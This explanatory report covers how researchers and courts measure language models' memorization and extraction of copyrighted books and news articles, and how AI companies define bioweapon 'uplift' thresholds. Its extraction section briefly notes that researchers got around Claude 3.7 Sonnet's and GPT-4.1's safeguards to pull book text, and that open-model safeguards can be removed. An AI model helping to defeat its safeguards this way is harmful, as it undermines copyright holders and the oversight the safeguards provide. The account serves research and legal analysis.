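
One side in a lawsuit could correctly say that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces 91 percent of *Harry Potter*, and the other could correctly say 43 percent, because the figure depends on the cut-off used. For their main results, Cooper and colleagues chose a low cut-off of 0.1 percent, which they consider conservative as scientific evidence of extraction. They add that copyright law may need a different cut-off, since a copy that takes thousands of prompts to obtain may pose little practical risk.

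The table also describes individual pieces, each of which the model produced after seeing the 50 tokens before it, so it doesn't show that a user could get the whole book from a single prompt. In a separate test, the researchers generated a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the first few words of the first chapter.

Commercial models are harder to test because companies add safeguards and hide the token probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025 by giving them the opening of a book and repeatedly asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

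One study used a different metric for long output. Its software finds runs of identical words in the same order as in the book, joins runs separated by small gaps, and discards any joined block with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of remaining matching words divided by the length of the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the score was 95.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent for Grok 3 and 4.0 percent for GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Generating the text cost about $120 with Claude and $2.44 with Gemini.

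These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most of the other attempts recovered less than 10 percent of a book. But a low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3 percent of the much longer *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700.

### Comparison with text the model never saw

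Shorter matches make it much harder to tell memorization from ordinary prediction. Cooper criticizes a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that models given further training could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of some books. The metric counted any run of five words that matched text anywhere in the book. Each prompt was a detailed summary about half as long as the passage to be recovered, and the models wrote 100 versions of each passage. Cooper thinks some of the paper's longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, but the paper has no comparison to show how much of the 85–90 percent comes from common phrases or from hints in the prompt.

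*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns that missing comparison into a formal test. It measures the probability the model gives to passages from its training data, and then to similar passages the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. The unseen passages are the baseline, because their probabilities show how well the model predicts this kind of text without having memorized it.

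In an extreme example, when asked to repeat a passage included in the prompt, a chat version of OLMo 2 32B succeeded with 70.1 percent of training passages and 70.6 percent of unseen passages. Without the unseen passages as a baseline, the first figure might look like evidence of extraction.

To test a particular passage, they rank its score among the scores of N unseen passages and calculate what statisticians call a conformal p-value:

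p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose 49 of 5,000 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage in question. Then p is 50/5,001, or about 0.01. If the passage were also unseen and came from the same kind of source, it would be equally likely to land at any rank, so a p-value this low would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The tester can choose a false positive rate in advance and claim memorization only when p is at or below that rate. With 5,000 unseen passages, p can't be lower than 1/5,001, so testing at a lower rate than that requires more passages.

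This guarantee depends on a fair match between the two sets of passages. It also applies to one passage at a time, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at the 1 percent level should expect about 50 false alarms.

The researchers applied the comparison to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later entries. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages, or about 377 apparent extractions. The false-positive floor, calculated from the unseen passages, was 1.84 percent, so roughly 92 matches would be expected from predictability alone. About 24 percent of the apparent extractions may therefore be false, although the comparison cannot identify which ones. As in the melanoma example, this share is high despite a low false positive rate because real cases are rare.

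With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced only 0.74 percent of the training passages, but the floor also fell, to 0.04 percent. That 0.04 percent was a single match, and the matched text turned out to be in the training data. The longer test produces fewer matches, but each one is much better evidence of copying. This supports the 50-token convention, at least for this model and this kind of text.

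A single probability cut-off would work badly for both 10-token and 50-token continuations. In a strict version of the test, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because the model could confidently predict many continuations of that length that it had never seen. For 50 tokens, a probability of about 0.000009 was enough. After subtracting false positives, the researchers found memorization in 2.64 percent of passages with the 50-token test and 1.06 percent with the 10-token test, at a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent. The raw match rate had been higher for 10 tokens than for 50.

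### Memorized text that nobody could sample

For books, the researchers compared a title from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with one that the same author published after the model's training ended. They paired *The Hunger Games*, for example, with Suzanne Collins's later novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations of older material from the newer book, including lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", because these had probably appeared elsewhere in the training data. The highest probability the model gave to any remaining 50-token passage became the threshold for the older book.

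Across four pairs of books, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorized essentially none of the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, in which only one passage passed the threshold.

A model may have memorized a passage even if it assigns the passage a probability of only 10⁻²¹. For a 50-token passage, that figure is the product of 50 token probabilities with a geometric mean of about 0.38. In an unseen book by the same author, even the most predictable 50-token passage scored no higher. If a passage from the older book is a thousand times more probable than that, the most likely explanation is that training left a trace of it in the model's weights. The evidence is the comparison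 between the two probabilities, both of which the tester can calculate exactly without having the model generate either passage.

Sampling a model until a very unlikely passage appears is infeasible. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

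Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and a user could obtain it in a realistic number of attempts. With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies when measured by exact copies, and at least 18.7 percent when measured by near copies. It could be accurate to report both that the model "memorized" 68.5 percent of the novel and that users can extract 12.3 percent of it.

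Unlike the Wikipedia results, the book results don't rest on a random sample, so their thresholds have no guaranteed false positive rate. If the newer novel is less predictable than the older one, the threshold will be too low. The researchers checked this by applying the highest threshold, 10⁻²¹, to every book and reporting how much text still passed as the threshold rose. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 55.6 percent of the text still passed at a threshold 100,000 times higher than the book's own.

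### Similarity without shared words

All of these metrics test for the original wording. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote scenes with the novel's characters and plot elements but in different sentences, and scored exactly zero. That score is correct for extraction, but a court might still find the scenes substantially similar to the novel.

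*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022), by Sarah Scheffler, Eran Tromer and Mayank Varia, is an early attempt to formalize substantial similarity itself. It uses description length, roughly the length of the shortest set of instructions that would produce a work. The framework compares how long the instructions for the later work must be for somebody who has the original and for somebody who has only the original's unprotected elements, such as its ideas. If having the original makes the instructions much shorter, the later work has taken a lot from the original's protected expression.

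Suppose describing a novel takes a million bits starting from its general idea alone, but only 50,000 bits if the description can also refer to an earlier novel. The earlier novel then supplied most of the content. Mechanical changes can't hide this, because an instruction such as "replace every name and reverse the chapters" adds little to the description. If two writers develop the same idea independently, referring to one book does little to shorten the description of the other.

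Description length is closely related to the probabilities in extraction tests. A model that gives a passage a probability of P can in principle encode it in about −log₂ P bits. A passage with a probability of 36 percent takes about 1.5 bits, and one with a probability of 10⁻²¹ takes about 70.

Scheffler and colleagues applied the framework to several well-known copyright cases and found that its results agreed with the rulings. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since they already knew the outcomes. No practical method can find the shortest description of a novel, so a court would have to rely on estimates. Someone would also first have to decide which elements are unprotected, which is often what the parties disagree about most.

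Mukherjee and Chang compare whole collections instead of pairs of works. Their software converts each text or image into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance between the two collections' averages in a suitable mathematical space. To test whether chance could explain that distance, it repeatedly shuffles the works between the collections and measures again. To conclude with 99 percent confidence that the sources differ, the original distance must exceed 99 percent of the shuffled distances. The test can often detect a difference with 5 to 10 images or 7 to 20 texts from each source. It distinguished AI-generated art from human art, while people in an earlier study could tell the two apart only about 58 percent of the time.

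Mukherjee and Chang take such differences as evidence that generative models mostly do not repeat their training data. But the differences do little to show whether a model infringes copyright. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's outputs are exact copies drawn at random from the reference collection and the rest are new. The copies shrink the measured distance by only 1 percent, so the model still looks distinct. A program that only reprinted one novel would also look distinct from a library of many novels. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that the test can miss rare copying and recommend a separate search for individual copies.

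A third approach uses a language model as the judge. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, built ten evaluators around European Union copyright law, which protects an "author's own intellectual creation". Some compare features such as narrative voice, characters and plot, while others cover defenses such as parody and quotation. Each evaluator divides its subject into smaller questions. For writing style, one question covers vocabulary and word length, and the model chooses one of five levels of similarity. The software then combines the answers using fixed weights.

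Researchers tested Llama 3.2 models on translations of historical Dutch literature. Further training on the books raised similarity scores on every feature relevant to infringement. A technique meant to make the models forget the books lowered the scores substantially but did not remove all the similarity.

The models already showed some similarity before any training on this collection. Two stories can share a common narrative voice without any copying, so a raw score needs a baseline, just as a 10-token match does. The five levels also have no established legal meaning, and general features of style may be ideas or conventions that copyright does not protect. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement. Until then, the scores are better suited to choosing which outputs a lawyer should read than to deciding infringement.

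### Memorization and infringement

Haviv and colleagues object to using memorization as a proxy for infringement, arguing that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A model may memorize phone numbers, stock phrases or other material that copyright does not protect. But an image model can draw a recognizable Super Mario in a scene that appears in no training image, and the picture may infringe because the character himself is protected.

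Haviv and colleagues also dispute what extraction shows about the model. Researchers obtained passages of *The Great Gatsby* by supplying other passages from it, so the procedure relied on prior knowledge of the book. Haviv and colleagues compare this to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive. An expert with special tools and prior knowledge may be able to reconstruct the file, but the drive does not hold a copy the way a drive with a readable PDF does. They would look for infringement in the output a model gives its users, and they emphasize that a user who writes a very specific prompt is partly responsible for the result.

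A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann take the opposing view, arguing that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under copyright law. If a short prompt brings out a long passage, the rest of the passage must have come from the model's weights, since the model has no other source. On their view, it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, because copyright law already covers copies that people can perceive only with a machine.

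The experiments partly address the objection about prompts. In the matched comparison, unseen passages get the same kind of prompt, so any general help from the prompt also raises the baseline. In the study of 200 books, prompts of up to 800 tokens did not make a newly published novel extractable, apart from its copyright notice and popular quotations. A few opening words also contain far too little information to reconstruct *Harry Potter*. The comparison with a deleted file is unconvincing for a book that a model can recite almost in full.

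It fits the least probable passages much better, because nobody could discover a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ by using the model. The tester must already have the text to calculate its probability, and the result is evidence more about the training process than about what a reader could obtain. Lemley and Cooper have proposed a legal test for when such a trace amounts to a "copy". Regurgitation rates are already an issue in the litigation against OpenAI.

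None of the extraction metrics separates protected expression from unprotected text, whatever the probability of extraction, so a model can score highly by reciting a list of facts. The metrics also don't measure whether the output could replace the original in the market, which Cooper treats as a separate question from both memorization and extraction. An evaluator can report which passages of a particular book a model reproduces, how closely, and after how many attempts, but someone still has to read those passages and decide how much of the author's own expression they contain.

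## What have courts made of copying statistics?

Judges have used copying statistics mainly as evidence of how much a model's users can obtain. None of the leading 2025 rulings set a percentage at which copying becomes unlawful.

The largest collection of such statistics comes from lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. The New York Times sued in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein is now hearing its case together with those of the Daily News group, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and several book authors. In September 2026 the parties asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed.

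OpenAI's main defense is fair use. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A use that serves a new purpose (a "transformative" use) is more likely to be fair.

### OpenAI's figures

The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its brief against the news publishers. The last two are from studies by the publishers' experts, as described by OpenAI. "Asserted works" are the articles the publishers are suing over.

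| Result | Whose study | Divided by | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 verbatim copies (0.00012%) | OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | How often users receive copied text |
| No copies | OpenAI's expert | Over 68,000 outputs, from prompts about 710 articles | Whether asking about an article brings out its text |
| 2.3% on average | OpenAI's expert | The text of 19 articles | How much a determined tester can recover |
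| Under 2.6% | Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Those publishers' asserted works | How many articles a heavy attack partly recovers |
| Under 4.4% on average | The same experts | The text of the articles partly recovered | How much of each such article comes out |

The rate of 0.00012 percent is relevant to market harm. If almost nobody receives an article's text from ChatGPT, few readers can be using those copies in place of the newspaper. But most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with news, so the rate is weak evidence of what happens when somebody wants an article. Even at that rate, 24 in 20 million, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies.

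OpenAI reports that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates in chat logs, from 0.00011 percent for the Times and the Daily News down to 0.000002 percent for The Intercept. The lowest figure is one in 50 million, so if The Intercept's expert found any copies, the search must have covered more than the 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a larger set of 88 million older logs. The rates may therefore have different denominators, even when they look alike.

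The result of zero for 710 articles does not rule out a large number across all the publishers' works. If such prompts could bring out 0.4 percent of the articles, a random sample of 710 would still contain none of them about 6 percent of the time. The publishers assert more than 10.8 million works, so 0.4 percent would be over 43,000 articles.

The adversarial study used more than 9,400 prompts on 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets. An average of 2.3 percent could mean that the tester recovered about a sentence from every article, or 44 percent of one article and nothing from the other 18. The difference would matter to a copyright owner because each article is a separate work.

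The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some of them on models that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI presents the result, under 2.6 percent of works, as small. If the publishers in that study owned all 10.8 million works, 2.6 percent would be about 280,000 articles, which could matter a lot if a court awards damages per article. The 10.8 million works also include articles that may never have been in the training data. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that OpenAI trained on only 6.3 million of the works.

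None of these figures shows whether a particular output infringes copyright. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that claiming an output is substantially similar to an article "would require a separate analysis of copyright infringement".

### The fight over the 20 million conversations

The publishers want to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) argue that OpenAI spoiled the sample. The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step, after OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs. They say they later learned that OpenAI already had 78 million conversations with identifying details removed, and tools to search them.

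The publishers also say OpenAI deleted or replaced 10 percent of the conversations selected for the sample. It replaced over a million because it had kept deleting logs after Judge Wang ordered it to preserve them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question. OpenAI then applied 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation, and Judge Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived a week before the end of fact discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. The publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which hampered their searches.

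OpenAI replied in August that the news plaintiffs' motion for discovery sanctions rests on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterization of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

Replacing a tenth of the sample would probably not change the verbatim rate much. If all 24 copies came from the 18 million original conversations, the 2 million missing conversations would have had to contain copies at nine times the rate of the rest to double the count. Chance is not a big problem either, since a count of 24 in a random sample is compatible with a true figure of roughly 15 to 36 per 20 million.

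The missing web-page conversations raise a more serious objection. A model can copy an article from memory or from a page it has just opened, and these raise different legal questions. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sought to file a brief that supported neither side and argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. A sample with too few web-page conversations would understate the copying that is harder to defend.

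Filters also affect the count. The 88 million older logs date from before OpenAI began to block regurgitated text. Logs from a filtered product show what reached users, which is relevant to market harm, but not how much the model has memorized.

The publishers have asked Judge Stein to penalize OpenAI's handling of the evidence by finding that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. That finding would replace the disputed number with a conclusion in the publishers' favor. Stein had not ruled on summary judgment by November 2, according to Rijo. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running account of the case, listed no decision on summary judgment or sanctions in late November.

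### The publishers' own cut-offs

The publishers' request for summary judgment relies on a different kind of number, the overlap between their articles and the copies that the companies made. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, The Times and the Daily News seek judgment only for articles where at least 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in the companies' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words.

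A 500-word article has 498 three-word sequences, so 399 must match. Changing one word in the middle of the article breaks the three sequences that contain it. A copy could differ in 33 scattered words and still pass, as long as 16 consecutive words stayed the same. The test allows for small differences between versions of an article but would exclude a paraphrase.

Ziff Davis uses word overlap instead. One of its tests requires that 80 percent of the article's words appear in the other text. A very long page could pass by accident, because it contains most common words. Ziff Davis therefore also requires that the shared words make up more than half of the distinct words in the two texts combined.

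Articles below the cut-offs go to a jury. The publishers consider those above them too clear to need a trial, and a high cut-off suits this purpose because it keeps false positives low. The publishers are not yet asking for a ruling against OpenAI on ChatGPT's outputs. They say this issue must wait for the decision on sanctions, and for now they press it only against Microsoft.

The book authors depend even less on output statistics. Filing as Class Plaintiffs (2026), they argue that OpenAI infringed when it downloaded their books from a pirate library and again when it copied them for training. On that theory, the infringement was complete before any user typed a prompt, so the output rate matters only to the fair use defense. In that defense, OpenAI (2026) says that text from the authors' books appears in no more than 0.00007 percent of conversations, typically a few dozen words at a time.

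### Examples instead of rates

In April 2025, at an earlier stage of these cases, Judge Stein let key claims go ahead, pointing to the many examples of allegedly infringing outputs in the complaints. The Times alone had attached more than 100 pages of them, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). At that stage the publishers needed only a plausible claim and did not have to show how often such outputs occurred.

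Judge Stein has also reached different results on summaries. In 2025 he rejected a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of news articles, because works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. OpenAI then argued that its summaries of novels were no different, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains. But he held that a jury could find a ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel, since it retold the plot and used the characters. A test for matching text could score both kinds of summary at zero, even though they differed legally in how much of the original was protected expression.

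In November 2025, Colleen McMahon, another judge in the same courthouse, refused Cohere's request to dismiss the claims over news summaries in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. Publishers including Forbes and The Guardian had sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, partly over summaries that they said tracked their articles closely. McMahon reportedly declined to apply a percentage test. That would be in line with *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline*, a 1999 case that also concerned summaries of news articles. In that case, the federal appeals court in New York held that a word count alone cannot decide infringement.

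### When a small amount is too small to matter

Copying statistics had more influence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Judge Vince Chhabria decided in California in June 2025. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models regurgitate their training text, but could not get any model to produce more than about 50 words of an author's book. Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate enough of the books "to matter", and rejected the authors' claim of market harm from regurgitation.

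Fifty words is slightly more than the 50 tokens that engineers usually require as proof of memorization. A passage of that length can therefore be good evidence that a model memorized a book but weak evidence that it harmed the book's sales, because one paragraph will not satisfy a reader who wants the whole book.

The finding covers only the books in the case. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of the first Harry Potter novel, so if J. K. Rowling had been the plaintiff, the same kind of test on that model could have given the judge very different evidence.

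Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, but he did not treat a low rate of copying as enough to protect every developer. He thought a model could also harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if those books repeated no sentences from the originals. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had offered almost no evidence of this harm. The publishers suing OpenAI now make that argument, and extraction rates do not measure this kind of harm.

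OpenAI relies on another number from an earlier case. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the New York appeals court held that Google could scan whole books and show searchers short snippets. The authors' researchers had collected at most 16 percent of a book by running many searches. OpenAI points out that the publishers' experts recovered less, under 4.4 percent of an article on average.

The comparison with Google's 16 percent is weaker than it sounds because Google had designed its service to show only tiny, scattered snippets and permanently blocked some parts of every book. The court relied on those features as well as on the total, and it did not hold that anything under 16 percent is fair. The 4.4 percent is also an average, and OpenAI's brief does not compare the most that anyone recovered from a single article with Google's 16 percent.

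In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court held that copying even a small percentage of a work can be unfair. A magazine had printed 300 to 400 words from President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, about 0.2 percent of the 200,000-word manuscript but at least 13 percent of the magazine's article. The Court found the use unfair partly because the magazine had taken the most important passages. The longest verbatim copies in the ChatGPT logs are much shorter, at 29 and 43 words, but whether they matter still depends on which words were copied.

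### A judge who compared the texts himself

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas did the comparison by hand. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points in a court opinion. Ross trained a competing AI search tool on legal questions that a contractor had written while consulting the headnotes.

Headnotes and questions about the same opinion often look alike even without copying, because both draw on the opinion's words. Judge Bibas therefore compared the headnote, the question and the opinion. If a question closely followed the headnote's wording but not the opinion's, he took that as strong evidence of copying. The opinion served as a baseline, as unseen passages do in a memorization test.

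In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, Judge Stephanos Bibas reviewed 2,830 headnotes and in February 2025 granted summary judgment on 2,243 of them, about 79 percent. For the rest, he did not think the copying was so obvious that a jury could reach only one conclusion. The percentage is a tally of his individual judgments, and he did not set a similarity score that a headnote had to pass.

The case also shows the limits of output statistics. Ross's tool never showed a headnote to its users, so its regurgitation rate was zero. Judge Bibas counted this in Ross's favor when he considered the amount taken, but he still rejected the fair use defense, chiefly because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw. A low regurgitation rate may not be enough for a developer whose product competes with the works it copied. Bibas noted, however, that Ross's tool was not generative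 AI.

The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided Ross's appeal on September 29, 2026. In an October brief, OpenAI argued that its own case differs materially from Ross's, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI relied instead on *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another California decision that found training on books transformative.

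### Does the model contain a copy?

European courts have considered whether a model is itself a copy of the works it has memorized, which can't be determined from the conversation logs. Two courts reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other in November 2025.

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple requests. The court compared the outputs with the originals and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. It held that the model's weights contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though these took the form of probabilities. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI could appeal.

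The Munich court did not consider what share of all ChatGPT conversations contained song lyrics. That share would surely have been tiny, like the rates in New York, and would have been irrelevant to whether the model contained these nine songs. A plaintiff who needs to prove only that a model contains a particular work can choose the works it reproduces best.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial, leaving a claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that a model that does not store or reproduce any of the works cannot be an infringing copy. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

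The cases differed in evidence as well as law. GEMA could show the court nine sets of lyrics that the model had output, while Getty did not try to prove that the weights held particular photographs. A claimant with good extraction results for specific images might present an English court with a harder question than Getty did.

The length of a copied passage may matter in *Like Company v. Google*, a case that a Hungarian court referred to the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. A press publisher sued Google after the company's chatbot summarized the publisher's report on a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. EU law gives press publishers a right over online use of their publications, with an exception for "individual words or very short extracts". The legislation does not set a word limit for the exception. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether a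 chatbot communicates a publication to the public when its answer partly matches the text and is too long for the exception.

The Court of Justice did not set a fixed length for protection in *Infopaq* (2009), an earlier case about ordinary copyright. A Danish media-monitoring company had stored 11-word extracts from newspaper articles. The Court held that extracts this short could be protected if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation, and left the national court to decide whether they did.

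### How easy is "straightforward"?

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and A. Feder Cooper predict that courts will treat a model as containing a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward. Their test depends on what people can get out of the model, not on how the weights store it. This fits the American statute's definition of a copy, which depends on whether people can perceive or reproduce the work from it. Under this test, a court might find that a model contains a copy of a song it outputs on request, but not of a passage that nobody could ever get it to output.

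"Straightforward" is still a standard, and an evaluator would need to put a number on it, which could be the number of attempts. To have at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a passage, an evaluator needs five attempts if the model produces it with a probability of 50 percent, 29 if the probability is 10 percent, and 299 if it is 1 percent. Based on the earlier results for Llama 3.1 70B, a limit of five attempts per passage would cover about 43 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, 29 attempts about 75 percent, and 299 attempts about 91 percent. For Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, each of these limits would cover less than half a percent. The choice of limit would therefore matter much more for a book the model has largely memorized than for one it has barely memorized.

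The effort needed to extract a work includes the text a user must supply as well as the number of attempts. Those tests required a copy of the book for the prompts, while GEMA's requests required little more than the name of a song. A useful measure would have to count both how much of the work the user must supply and how much the model returns. By that measure, the near-complete *Harry Potter* that researchers generated from a few opening words would exceed almost any cut-off.

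The evaluator would also have to decide whether to test the model or the product. Someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, while a ChatGPT user has to get past OpenAI's filter. If "straightforward" refers to what an ordinary customer can do, the same weights might count as containing a copy if a company releases them but not if it keeps them behind a filter. That would be odd for a test of what the model contains, but it makes sense for a test of harm to the author.

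Recovering articles in the publishers' studies against OpenAI would be hard to call straightforward on average. It took more than 250 million prompts to partly recover at most about 280,000 articles, or nearly 900 prompts per recovered article. But that average includes prompts spent on articles that yielded nothing, and some articles could have come out on the first try. To apply Lemley and Cooper's test, a court would need the number of attempts for each article.

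## How do evaluators decide that a model gives "meaningful uplift"?

AI companies have also written their own standards, which can be as vague as those in copyright law. Several companies have promised stronger safeguards once a model could give people meaningful or significant help with a biological or chemical weapon. Evaluators call such help "uplift", meaning how much better a person can do with a model than a similar person can without it. Experiments with volunteers can measure uplift, but someone still has to decide how much is meaningful.

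### Who gets help, and compared with what

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for help to people with limited skills or resources. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, and Google DeepMind's equivalent from September 2025 set out how the companies handle severe risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its framework as still the foundation of its approach. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the three documents side by side.

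| Company | Who gets help | To do what | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
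| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out certain reference scenarios | Enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated in the quoted wording |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds both concern help given to similar people, but OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers using it. DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm that follows, so an evaluator would have to estimate how often people would try to cause that harm and succeed, as well as how much the model helps them.

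None of the three thresholds contains a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 policy, objects that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The problem is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the policies of 12 companies, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the policies used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

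OpenAI and Anthropic also have higher thresholds for help to skilled people. Anthropic's threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from the leading few hundred or so. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for this comparison. Unlike OpenAI's 2021 baseline, which predates ChatGPT, it includes early chatbots.

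### A baseline that stays in 2021

A fixed baseline helps evaluators notice small improvements that add up. If each new model makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the model before it, a company that acts only when the chance doubles will never act by comparing each model with the last one. Compared with a fixed starting point, the third new model raises the chance 2.2-fold and crosses the threshold. Stelling and colleagues warn of a similar drift when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, since all of them could weaken their standards together.

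Evaluators can't recreate OpenAI's 2021 baseline in a trial today, because the internet has since gained better tutorials and a great deal of text written with AI. Blocking chatbots doesn't remove any of this material. Suppose 4 percent of novices could have done a task with the internet of 2021, 6 percent can do it with today's internet, and 9 percent can do it with a model. A trial today would find a 1.5-fold improvement, but the improvement over OpenAI's baseline would be 2.25-fold. As the internet improves, a trial with a current control group will increasingly understate the improvement that OpenAI's threshold refers to.

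A fixed baseline also has the drawback that, over time, even a weak new model may exceed it, because the comparison credits the model with help that people could already get from other models. A fixed baseline is better for judging how much danger AI has added in total, while a comparison with today's alternatives is more useful for deciding whether restricting a particular model would make anyone safer. Anthropic's policy allows for both. The company promises to analyze the absolute risk from its models, and it requires approval from its board and an oversight trust if its case for proceeding relies heavily on comparison with other companies' models.

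### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials use the same design as randomized medical trials. Researchers recruit people who resemble the actors described in the threshold and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the internet and the model, and the control group gets only the internet. Random assignment should roughly balance skill and motivation between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

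The researchers also choose an outcome measure, ideally before they see any data, as a proxy for the ability to cause harm. It might be whether participants finish a laboratory task, how many questions they answer correctly, or how highly experts rate the plans they write. The researchers then calculate an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' results, and a confidence interval, which is a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

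### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, which companies use to block dangerous requests. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus. The people judging success did not know which participants had used a model.

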